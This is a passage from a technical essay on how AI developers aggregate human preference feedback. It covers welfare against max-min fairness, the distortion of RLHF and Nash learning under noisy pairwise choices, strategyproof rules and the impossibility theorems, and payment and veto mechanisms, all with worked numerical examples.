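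The fairness rule reduces the lender's profit only slightly when the lender makes decisions over many rounds. It can lend at a small loss to people whose scores are likely to improve, and some of them later become profitable customers. This model measures the lender's profit rather than the welfare of the people it serves, so its numbers don't carry over to AI models. But an AI developer may have a similar option. If the last group in the policy A and B example does badly because the model has seen little of its language, collecting more data could make policy A useful to that group too. The welfare loss of 60% to 80% assumes that the available policies never improve.

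Defenders of fairness rules argue instead that total welfare is the wrong measure when a group is badly served. Bertsimas and colleagues note a standard criticism that maximising the total can greatly harm a few people for the benefit of the whole. Max-min fairness is based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the least well off. On this view, the 80% figure measures how much the majority was gaining from an arrangement that gave the last group nothing, so it doesn't count against the rule.

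A practical version of this reply is that an efficient plan produces no welfare if people refuse to accept it. Bertsimas and colleagues began with air traffic, where delays cost US airlines about $10 billion a year. Researchers had proposed schedules that would reduce the total cost, but most were never adopted, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

This reply is convincing when the alternative is a chatbot that gives one group dangerous medical advice. It is weaker for policy B with 100 groups, where 99 groups each give up 0.8 so that one can gain 0.2, a loss of 396 units of value for every unit gained. Someone who thinks the last group's situation under policy A is terrible could argue that its value there should be far below 0. But if that value is low enough, B has the higher total, and maximising welfare selects the same policy as max-min fairness.

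A developer can also choose a rule between the two extremes. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to divide a limited budget of human feedback among people whose preferences an AI would otherwise guess. They proved that maximising average accuracy can leave a group below its minimum requirement even when the budget could meet every group's requirement. They also proved that suitable group weights fix this while keeping average accuracy as high as the requirements allow.

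The same approach works for policies A and B if the developer sets a floor. To guarantee the last group 0.05, the model uses policy B a quarter of the time. It then loses 15% of total welfare with two groups and 20% with a hundred, compared with 60% and 80% under full max-min fairness. In general, a model that follows the fair policy a fraction t of the time and the welfare-maximising policy otherwise loses at most a fraction t of total welfare, however many groups there are.

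## How much is lost because users only say which answer they prefer?

To maximise welfare or apply any of these fairness rules, a developer has to know how much people value each answer. In the earlier example, 51 lukewarm people outvoted 49 keen ones because everyone only picked the answer they preferred. A majority with mild preferences can also win when choices are noisy. Suppose 70% of users value answer a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 30% value b at 1 and a at 0. Answer b has nearly twice the welfare, 0.30 against 0.154. But if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 4.6, the majority pick a 73% of the time and the minority pick b 99% of the time, so a wins about 52% of comparisons.

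The minority cares four and a half times as much as the majority, but its choices are only about twice as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 23). Once someone is almost certain to pick an answer, caring more can hardly change their choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a similar 70–30 example in which the minority's values can be arbitrarily large, so the loss from following the majority can be too. They also show that, under certain assumptions about the data, RLHF in effect takes a weighted average of users' preferences, giving the least weight to the people whose choices are most predictable.

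### If people never choose at random

The classical theory of distortion assumes that people rank the answers without error, so a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. Worst-case distortion then grows with the number of answers, m. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is at least of order √m, even if the voting rule can choose at random and each person's values add up to 1. For rules that don't use chance, distortion is at least of order m², and for the Borda rule it is infinite.

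An example with 100 answers and ten equal groups, each with a different favourite, shows where √m comes from. Any rule must give at least one of these favourites a probability of 10% or less. Suppose the group that ranks this answer first values it at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else is really indifferent and values all 100 answers at 0.01. The neglected favourite then has a welfare of 0.109, and every other answer has 0.009. The rule's expected welfare is at most 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7. With 10,000 answers and 100 groups, the same example gives a distortion of about 51.

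A language model can write an enormous number of answers to a single prompt, so a guarantee that weakens with the square root of that number would be almost worthless.

### What noisy choices reveal

Gölz and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that people's choices are noisy. In their model, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and these values can differ between people in any way. The developer samples n people at random, shows each of them one or more random pairs of answers, and sees only which answers they choose. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same β.

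Noise in users' choices helps show how strongly they prefer an answer, because someone who barely prefers it will sometimes pick the other one. If the chance of picking an answer rose linearly with the difference in value between the two, its win rate across the population would show exactly how their average values compared. But the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as that difference grows, so win rates understate strong preferences.

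When each person gives one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Their example is a person who picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Then β = ln 99, or about 4.6, and e^(−β) = 1/99. The formula gives 2.298 × 100/98 = 2.34, so the best method can guarantee only about 43% of the highest achievable welfare.

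The proof uses an example in which comparisons can't distinguish a valuable answer from worse ones. Suppose 18.7% of people value answer a at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value a at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the minority's strong preference for a balances the majority's mild preference against it, so a wins half its comparisons against each of the other answers. Those answers also split evenly among themselves. But a has a welfare of 0.187, about 2.3 times as high as the 0.081 of each other answer. As the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards 0, and the minority shrinks to keep the comparisons even, this ratio approaches 2.34.

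Statisticians call this an identification failure: different populations produce exactly the same data. Here every comparison is equally likely to go either way, whichever answer is the valuable one, so a developer can only guess. In this example, guessing gives a distortion of about 1.4 with two answers and 2.27 with 100, because a random guess among 100 almost always misses the valuable answer. Adding answers therefore increases the worst-case distortion, but only up to the limit in the formula. Brodkey and colleagues extend this lower bound to policies that treat groups differently, if group membership reveals nothing about preferences. They also show that it holds for any number of people, even if the developer uses earlier choices to decide which pair to show next.

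### How Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer people prefer. It looks for a mix of answers no other mix beats in average pairwise comparisons. When nothing restricts the mix, NLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the earlier example with three colours, the Borda rule picks red, but blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so a maximal lottery always picks blue. If majorities of equal size preferred red to green, green to blue and blue to red, the lottery would pick each colour a third of the time.

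Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the formula above, so no method has a better guarantee. Their proof compares the Bradley-Terry curve with two straight lines. As the difference in value between two answers rises from 0 to 1, the chance of choosing the better one rises from 50% to 99%. The curve lies below its tangent at 0, where it is steepest, and above the chord that joins its two ends. The tangent has a slope of β/4, or 1.149, and the chord has a slope of 0.49.

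Suppose NLHF's answer is worth u to someone and a rival answer is worth v. Then

(chance of choosing NLHF's answer) − 1/2 ≤ 1.149u − 0.49v

If u is larger, the tangent limits the left side to 1.149(u − v), which can't exceed the right side because 0.49v is at most 1.149v. If v is larger, the chord limits the left side to 0.49(u − v), which can't exceed the right side either.

We now take the rival to be the policy with the highest welfare and average the inequality over everyone. NLHF wins at least half its comparisons against any policy, so the left side averages at least 0. Therefore 1.149 times NLHF's welfare is at least 0.49 times the best possible welfare. Dividing both sides by 0.49 shows that the best possible welfare is at most 2.34 times NLHF's, which matches the lower bound.

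### Why ordinary RLHF can lose more

RLHF's reward model ranks answers by Borda count, so an answer's score depends on which rivals it faced. To bound the loss, Gölz and colleagues must compare both the Borda winner and the best answer with the average rival, so they use the tangent and chord twice, which squares the factor of 2.34. They also construct populations for which RLHF does worse than NLHF's guarantee at every β. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also found that DPO follows the Borda count.

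The table applies their formulas to four values of β, with no limit on how far training can change the model:

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst-case distortion of NLHF | Worst-case distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Developers usually limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. They measure drift by KL divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for different answers move away from their starting values. NLHF keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within this limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

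Consider three answers, with β = 4.6. Suppose 96% of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value only b, at 1. The starting model gives a and b half the time each and almost never gives c, and the drift limit keeps c rare. The best available policy gives a, whose welfare is 0.21, compared with 0.04 for b. But if nearly all the comparisons involve c, then a wins 4.6% of them and b wins 4.9%, because the 4% who value b almost always choose it over c. The reward model therefore scores b above a, and RLHF moves the model towards b and loses about four-fifths of the achievable welfare. People would choose a over b 70% of the time, but the data hardly ever compare the two. In a version of this example with β = 10, the best policy's welfare can be more than 600 times RLHF's.

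This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later showed that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. They found that, in a representative case, the distortion of RLHF with capped rewards grows roughly in proportion to β × B. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. If the frequencies match, distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, as it is for NLHF.

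A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons between the starting model's own answers instead of reusing comparisons of other models' answers. This makes RLHF's worst-case loss much smaller, but some loss remains because the lower bound on NLHF's loss also applies to RLHF.

### Why more users don't remove the loss

All these distortion figures describe the limit as n goes to infinity. With fewer people there is also sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but adding people does not change the distortion.

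More data can even lower welfare. In the 70–30 example at the start of this section, the worse answer, a, wins 52% of comparisons on average. If 100 people each give one comparison, b, the better answer, wins more of them about 37% of the time by chance, counting half of any ties. With 10,000 people, that happens less than 0.1% of the time. If the developer always uses the answer with more wins, expected welfare falls from about 0.21 with 100 people to 0.154 with 10,000.

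Distortion depends on how consistently people pick the answer they prefer and how much they disagree with each other. If someone nearly always picks her favourite, the developer learns little about how much she likes it, so the worst-case distortion is higher. Noisier choices reduce it, but the developer then needs more people to distinguish a small preference from chance.

If everyone has the same values, the answer with the higher win rate is always the better one and nothing is lost. Brodkey and colleagues prove a version of this for partial agreement, using the gap between the average value people would get from their own favourite answers and the welfare of the best single policy. With unlimited data, NLHF loses at most (D − 1) times this gap in welfare, where D is the distortion bound. If the best policy has a welfare of 0.80 and people's own favourites would give them 0.85, NLHF loses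 at most 0.067 when β = 4.6. It then keeps at least 92% of the best achievable welfare, compared with the general guarantee of 43%.

New users can therefore increase this loss by adding stronger disagreements, particularly between a small group that cares intensely and a large group that hardly cares.

### What richer feedback could change

A developer who assumes that disagreement is symmetric can recover the right ranking without asking people for more information. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's values are as likely to lie a given distance above the population's average as the same distance below it. Under this assumption, the answer that wins more than half its comparisons always has the higher average value. Their sign estimator trains the reward model to predict which answer wins each comparison rather than match the win rate. In tests with simulated users based on real people,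 it cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%.

More people help here. In the version of the method that Aouad and colleagues analyse most fully, the error falls at a rate of n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many people. But in the 70–30 example, the minority lies much further from the average than the majority does. This breaks the symmetry assumption, so the method would still pick a.

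Asking each person the same question several times can reveal strong preferences without assuming symmetry. In the earlier example, 18.7% of people love the hidden answer, a. If everyone compares a with the same rival three times, and the noise is independent each time, a wins all three comparisons for 22.9% of people and loses all three for 18.7%, even though it wins exactly half the comparisons overall. Asking twice wouldn't be enough, because a would win both comparisons as often as it lost both.

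*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) turns this into a method for ranking AI models. One of its algorithms gives extra weight to consistent choices. With three repetitions, a 3–0 result counts 1.83 and a 2–1 result counts 0.5. The ratio is 3.7, compared with 3 under ordinary vote-counting. The extra weight is enough to put the hidden answer first in the example above.

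Let Δ be the smallest gap in average value between any two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that being able to ask for about log(1/Δ) repetitions per person and task is both necessary and sufficient. This number doesn't depend on n. Another of their algorithms varies the number of repetitions at random, so that most people answer only a few times and the average number stays constant however small Δ is.

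Existing data rarely contain such repetitions. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. Collecting more votes per person won't help if the training method ignores who cast them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both RLHF and NLHF even when each person gives many comparisons. People may also remember their first choice and repeat it, so the later choices would add no information.

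Even independent repetitions may not show how much people care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would treat these as equally important improvements. If the noise in people's choices mostly reflects how easy two answers are to tell apart, we can be less confident of avoiding the √m result than the formulas suggest.

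Another option is to have each person rank three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes why Chidambaram and colleagues propose three-way feedback. They argue that two-way choices can mix up the preferences of different groups in ways that no amount of such data can untangle. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises a related problem, that forcing people to choose can make indifference look like disagreement. A "no preference" option would separate some of the lukewarm majority from people who care.

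Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This reportedly took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the preferred answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

Whitfill and Slocum wanted to learn which improvements matter most to a single developer, so they didn't have to weigh one person's preferences against another's. With a whole population, rich people could say they would pay more because they have more money. Whitfill and Slocum put labellers on a common scale by dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but this also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel overall. The labellers also didn't pay what they said they would, so users asked in the same way could exaggerate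 without paying more.

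## What does it cost to remove every incentive to misreport?

When a developer averages people's reports, anyone with an unusual preference can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose ten people rate how blunt a model's medical advice should be, from 0 to 10. Nine want 4 and the tenth wants 6, so honest reports average 4.2. If the tenth person says 10, the average rises to 4.6, which is closer to what she wants.

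People can also gain by lying about things they don't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, gives an example with two people and two features of an answer, say brevity and warmth. The first person cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer a scores 0.5 on both features, while answer b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. Answer a has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But if the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, a appears to be worth 0 to her, and b, which she prefers, wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

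If a third person joins who also cares only about warmth, the same lie fails, because a now wins by 1 to 0.75. Under max-min fairness, adding people doesn't prevent such a lie from working. Suppose everyone except the first person cares equally about both features, so they value a at 0.5 and b at 0.375. With honest reports, a model that must always give one answer gives a, because nobody gets less than 0.5 from it. If the first person pretends to dislike warmth, she appears to get nothing from a, and the rule switches to b however many other people there are.

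Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can destroy nearly all the welfare under an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of people's total value. In their proof, one person can claim values as strong as everyone else's combined. Suppose 99 people value option a at 1 and option b at 0, and one person values a at 0 and b at 0.01. If she claims that b is worth 100 to her, b wins by 100 to 99, and total welfare falls from 99 to 0.01. Capping each person's reported values at 1 prevents this. In a population of n, one person who lies to her own advantage can then lower average welfare by at most 1/n, so the possible harm shrinks as the population grows.

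Asking people to choose between two answers limits how much they can exaggerate, since the most anyone can do is always pick the same one. But someone with a mild preference, who might honestly pick the better answer 73% of the time, can still gain influence by picking it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that under ordinary RLHF, this kind of exaggeration always benefits the person doing it when choices are noisy. If she is one of 100 people, exaggerating raises the chance that the model gives her preferred answer by about 0.27 percentage points.

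In their model, nobody can gain by lying once everyone always picks the answer they prefer, because each question has two possible answers and the trained model gives each in proportion to its votes. If the developer instead trains the model to give only the highest-scoring of several answers, people can still gain by lying, as in the earlier example with three colours.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

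A developer might look for a strategyproof rule, under which no one ever gains by lying. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that use no chance, have at least three possible winning answers, and let people rank the answers in any order. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

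In 1977 Gibbard extended this result to rules that use chance but take only people's rankings as input. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either uses only one person's ranking or can only choose between the same two answers. If the rule must also pick any answer that everyone ranks first, it has to draw a person at random, with fixed odds, and choose her favourite. No one can gain by lying, because an honest report gets a person her favourite if she is drawn, and her report has no effect if she isn't.

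Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to prove that, without payments, any strategyproof method for n people achieves at most 1/n of the optimal welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Suppose each person has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. Always giving the compromise produces an average welfare of 0.99. Giving a random person's favourite produces an average of 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten people and 0.001 for a thousand.

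A rule that reliably found the compromise would have to respond to people's second choices. In some populations, someone could then gain by ranking the compromise last to improve her favourite's chances.

If nobody values any answer below 0, picking a random person and using their favorite answer achieves at least 1/n of the best possible welfare on average, because each of the n people has a 1/n chance of getting their own best answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when they measure welfare as the gain over tossing a coin between two answers. Some people's values are then negative and can cancel other people's gains.

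The 1/n limit also applies only when there are many possible answers. A rule that ignores everyone and picks one of m answers at random is strategyproof, and on average it keeps at least 1/m of the best possible welfare when values aren't negative. With four fixed settings, a strategyproof rule therefore never has to lose more than three-quarters of that welfare on average, whether there are ten users or a billion. The loss can keep growing with the population only if the number of possible answers grows too, which is plausible for a language model's free text but less so for a settings menu.

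### A gap in the proof for random rules

The proof is sound for rules that don't use chance. For random rules, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat every rule based on one person's ranking as if it always chose her first choice, but Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that sometimes choose an answer she ranks lower. For example, a rule could draw a random person and toss a coin between her top two answers. This is strategyproof, because naming any other pair would replace at least one of those answers with one she likes less. In the example above, this rule picks the compromise half the time, so average welfare is about 0.5 however many people there are.

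A harder example closes this gap for rules that use only rankings. Suppose each person has 99 private favourites, all worth about 1 to her alone, and ranks the compromise just below them. A ranking-based rule that treats all answers alike can't give the compromise more than a 1% chance, because otherwise she could gain by reordering her list. Adding more private favourites lowers this limit towards 0. Rules that choose between two fixed answers don't help much either, because when many different answers could be the compromise, a fixed pair usually won't include it.

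This proof does not settle how well strategyproof rules can do when they use chance and also ask how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that fully describing such rules is a long-standing open problem.

### What a random person's choice costs on real data

A thousand people rarely each have a different favourite and share one neglected compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied real preferences using four datasets in which people chose between two options. They estimated each person's values from that person's choices, then compared the random-person rule with the policy that maximised welfare.

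| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more and doesn't seem to depend on the number of people. The food data come from 19 people and the chatbot data from 2,387, yet the two losses differ by only 5 points.

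If every question mattered equally, a 60-point gap would mean a loss of about 40%. The actual loss for chatbot answers is 26%, so people must agree more on the questions where more welfare is at stake.

These percentages probably overstate the loss that strategyproofness requires. Every question has two options, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a separate majority vote on each is also strategyproof if a person's total value is the sum of her values across questions. A majority vote loses no value when the two sides feel equally strongly, whereas the random-person rule sometimes gives the minority's answer.

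The estimates also depend on how well a few features capture what people care about. For the chatbot data, Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced each answer to 15 features. They also assumed that people had chosen honestly.

### When the median is enough

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to separate majority votes because the structure of people's preferences rules out some rankings of whole policies. The bluntness scale has another useful structure, which lets the developer use the median if everyone prefers settings closer to their own ideal. The median is the middle report when all the reports are sorted.

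In the opening example the median is 4, and it stays at 4 whether the tenth person says 6 or 10. Someone whose ideal is above the median can move it only by reporting a value below it, which moves the median further from her ideal. The median also minimises the total distance between the model's setting and people's ideals, because any move away from it is a move away from at least half of them. Strategyproofness therefore adds nothing to this total, for any n.

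With more than one scale, removing every incentive to misreport can raise the total distance above the minimum, but only by a limited factor that doesn't depend on population. Ma and Peng (2026) review the known results in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. With two scales, the best strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can produce a total distance 1.41 times the minimum, and a random rule reduces this to 1.27. Taking the median separately on each scale keeps the total within 1.547 times the minimum for any number of scales. The guarantees are weaker when the developer must place two versions of a model.

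Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a median method for RLHF. They assume that each person's value for an answer is a weighted sum of d features, and that the model can adjust each feature without changing the others. The second assumption removes the reason for the lie about warmth. The lie helped only because the briefer answer was also colder, and a model that could be both brief and warm would satisfy both people. Real features may be harder to separate, since a shorter answer also has less room for caveats.

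The method has three steps:

1. It estimates each person's feature weights from her s comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. It takes the median weight for each feature, considering every set of weights within those margins.
3. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The model can set each feature separately, so its choice for each one depends on whether the median weight is positive or negative. In effect, people vote on whether they want more or less of each feature. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Estimation errors leave a possible gain of order √(d/s), so quadrupling the number of comparisons each person makes halves the limit on what anyone can gain by lying.

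### How the median method's loss changes with population

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method's welfare loss is at most of order

√(d/n) + n√(d/s)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The first term falls as more people take part. The second grows with n, and keeping it constant requires s to grow with n². For Community Alignment, Wojtowicz and colleagues had about 57 comparisons per person. If that were enough for 100 people, the formula would call for 5,700 comparisons from each of 1,000 people. The total would rise from 5,700 to 5.7 million.

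This is an upper bound, and the true requirement is probably much smaller. The proof replaces people's true weights with estimated ones, one person at a time, and adds up the largest possible effect of each replacement. But if every estimate of a feature's weight is off by at most 0.1, the median of those estimates is also off by at most 0.1, however many people there are. The formula keeps the factor of n even when everyone has identical values, although adding people who agree seems unlikely to make the result that much worse. A sharper proof could probably replace that factor with one that depends on the number of features.

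The first term, by contrast, can make the loss look too small. It falls with population only if the median and the average are the same in the population as a whole. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1, while the other 40% give it a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the method adds as much of the feature as it can. The average is −0.34, so welfare would be higher if the model removed the feature. Recruiting more people makes the developer more confident in adding the feature, which is still the wrong choice. The same loss occurs when a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones, and the median causes it even when the developer has measured everyone's weights perfectly.

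### Are exact guarantees necessary in a large population?

One person among millions has little reason to lie if her report almost never changes the result. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) formalizes this idea by relaxing ordinary strategyproofness in two ways. First, honesty only has to be approximately the best choice, with the possible gain from lying shrinking towards 0 as the population grows. Second, it only has to be so on average, for someone who knows roughly how other people are likely to report but not exactly what each will say. The definition assumes that the other reports are independent draws from the same distribution and that every possible report has some chance of appearing.

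A vote between two leading answers shows why this is easier to satisfy. A lie can change the outcome only if the count is otherwise within a vote or two of a tie. When each of the other voters is equally likely to support either answer, the chance of an exact tie is 8% among 100 people, 0.8% among 10,000 and 0.08% among a million. If the population leans even slightly to one side, the chance falls much faster as the population grows.

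Some rules reward misreporting even when the population is large. In an auction where winners pay whatever they bid, bidders gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them, no matter how many others take part. Azevedo and Budish classified well-known rules for auctions, school places and university courses by whether participants can still gain by misreporting in a large market. They found evidence of harmful misreporting in practice only for rules where participants can.

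The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School replaced such a rule with one that satisfies their definition. In its training manual, the school told students not to strategise, because each was "only one of 1600 students" and couldn't influence the prices.

Azevedo and Budish also prove that their weaker requirement sacrifices almost nothing in large markets. Roughly, if a rule produces a good outcome when people report strategically and correctly predict each other's behaviour, another rule can produce nearly the same outcome from honest reports. For a developer with millions of independent reports, this is a much better prospect than keeping 1/n of the welfare.

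Small individual gains from lying can still add up. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) notes that large-market guarantees limit these gains "agent by agent" and assume that people will settle for an approximately optimal strategy. In ordinary RLHF, the gain from always picking the preferred answer shrinks in proportion to 1/n but never reaches 0. If everyone takes it, their choices lose the noise that the developer needs to tell who cares a lot from who hardly cares.

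### Groups that coordinate

A group that makes up a fixed share of the population can distort the average just as much when the population is large. Suppose a million people report how blunt the model should be, and 90% want 4 while 10% want 6. If the 10% agree to say 10, the average moves from 4.2 to 4.6, as it did when one person in ten lied. Azevedo and Budish's definition doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people report independently.

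The median on a single scale resists manipulation by organised groups as well as by individuals. To raise it, a group would need someone whose ideal is at or below the median to report a value above it, and that person would end up worse off.

When several features are put to a vote, groups can trade votes. Suppose there are three equally large groups, and each values a different one of three features at 3 and the other two at −1 each. In separate majority votes, all three features fail and everyone gets 0. If two groups agree to vote for each other's features, each of them gets 2 and the third group gets −2. If all three groups make a deal, every feature passes and each group gets 1. Misreporting raises total welfare in both cases because it lets people express how much they care, but the first deal leaves the third group worse off.

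One response is to treat each group as a single player when designing the rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) does this, assuming that each group wants to maximise the chance that the model gives its favourite answer. Under its method, a group does best by naming its true favourite. It may still gain by misreporting its other preferences, but only up to a limit.

Research on AI feedback in 2025 and 2026 has dealt more with how people could manipulate training than with how often they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse the problem mathematically, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use choices that people made without knowing about these rules. Azevedo and Budish collected evidence of actual misreporting from auctions, schools and universities, where participants had a personal stake in the result. A paid contractor comparing chatbot answers usually has less to gain, and may not know how the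 developer will combine the choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

But contractors also form a small pool. InstructGPT used 40, so if they all did the same amount of work, any five who coordinated would control an eighth of the comparisons. If one company told all 40 how to choose, the developer would get only one independent opinion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists several reasons why contractors' feedback may not reflect the public's preferences, including inattention, ideology and how the platform hires them.

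## Can payments or a right to opt out lower that cost?

If people can pay, a developer can remove every individual incentive to lie and still choose the policy with the highest total value. Without payments, a strategyproof rule may keep only 1/n of that total. The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, developed between 1961 and 1973, which charges each person for the loss that her report causes everyone else.

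Suppose three people must share one answer, A or B. Compared with B, A is worth $5 more to the first person, $4 more to the second and $6 less to the third. The total is $3 in favor of A, so the rule picks A.

| Person | Value of A over B | Total for the other two | Choice without her | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −2 | B | 2 |
| Second | 4 | −1 | B | 1 |
| Third | −6 | 9 | A | 0 |

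The first person can't change her price, because it depends only on what the others report. In effect she can buy A for 2, and A is worth 5 to her, so she has no reason to hide its value. The third person could get B by reporting −10, but she would then pay 9 to avoid a loss of 6.

The $3 has to go to someone whose preferences don't count in the decision, such as the developer. If the three people shared it equally, the third person could gain by reporting −8. A would still win, but the others' payments would rise to $4 and $3, and her share would rise from $1 to $2.33.

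VCG payments don't stop people from coordinating their lies. If the first two both report 10, A wins and neither is decisive, so neither pays anything. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, adds that algorithms can learn to collude without communicating, which the usual definitions of group manipulation don't cover.

### Why payments shrink as the population grows

In the earlier example, 51 people who valued answer a at 0.1 outvoted 49 who valued b at 1. Under VCG, b wins by 49 to 5.1, and nobody pays, because no single report could change the result.

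*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) proves a general version of this. Under its payment rule, everyone pays an equal share of a project's cost if it goes ahead, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays extra. As n grows, the chance that anyone pays extra goes to zero, because the total is rarely close enough to a tie for one report to change the decision.

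So the money that leaves the group is a negligible cost in a large population. But Hellwig's result requires everyone to take part, including people who value the project at less than their share of its cost. If they could refuse, the payments would no longer cover it.

### What happens when everyone has a veto

In the three-person example, the third person loses 6 and gets no compensation. A right to opt out could protect her. If she had the strongest form of that right, a veto, the others would have to pay her at least 6 to accept A, which they could afford, since A is worth 9 to them. The economist Ronald Coase suggested that people who can bargain easily will reach an efficient deal of this kind.

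Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when people's values are private, the probability that a project goes ahead falls to zero as the group grows, even if everyone knows that the project is worthwhile overall. Rob (1989) reached a similar result earlier in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, lists the conditions behind both results: people's values are private and independent, contributions are voluntary, the budget balances, and the group can't exclude anyone from the benefits.

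For example, suppose each person is equally likely to value a project at 2 or at 0, and it costs 0.8 per person. With 100 people, the project is worth its cost 98% of the time. People who value it at 0 won't contribute, so the others have to cover the whole cost. But anyone who values it at 2 can claim to value it at 0 and pay nothing. She loses by lying only if her report decides whether the project goes ahead, so the most she will pay is 2 times the chance that her report is decisive.

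| People | Chance of being decisive, at most | Most the group can expect to raise | Cost of the project | Highest possible chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 8 | 80 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 80 | 8,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 800 | 800,000 | 0.1% |

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) describes the same problem when a change helps some people and hurts others. Winners understate their gains to avoid paying, and losers exaggerate their losses to get more compensation. One of the paper's real examples is the American oil industry, where owners broadly agreed that running each oil field as a single unit was efficient. Yet more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas still weren't fully unified.

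### Which assumption does the work?

In the table, the amount the group can raise grows with √n, while the cost grows with n. If the project cost 80 however many people used it, a million people could raise ten times that. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) shows that when the cost doesn't depend on n, voluntary provision approaches the ideal level as n grows, as long as that level is bounded. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that the probability of the project going ahead can approach 1 if the cost grows more slowly than √n, and falls to 0 if the cost grows faster.

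A global model's behaviour is a similar kind of good, because every user gets it and nobody uses it up, though none of these economists wrote about AI models. The cost of training the model once may hardly depend on n, so the theorem is less of an obstacle there. But if one user in ten dislikes a change in the model's behaviour, the total compensation needed to win their consent grows in proportion to n. A veto would therefore block contested changes in a large population, including changes that raise total welfare.

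Relaxing the other conditions can also rescue the project:

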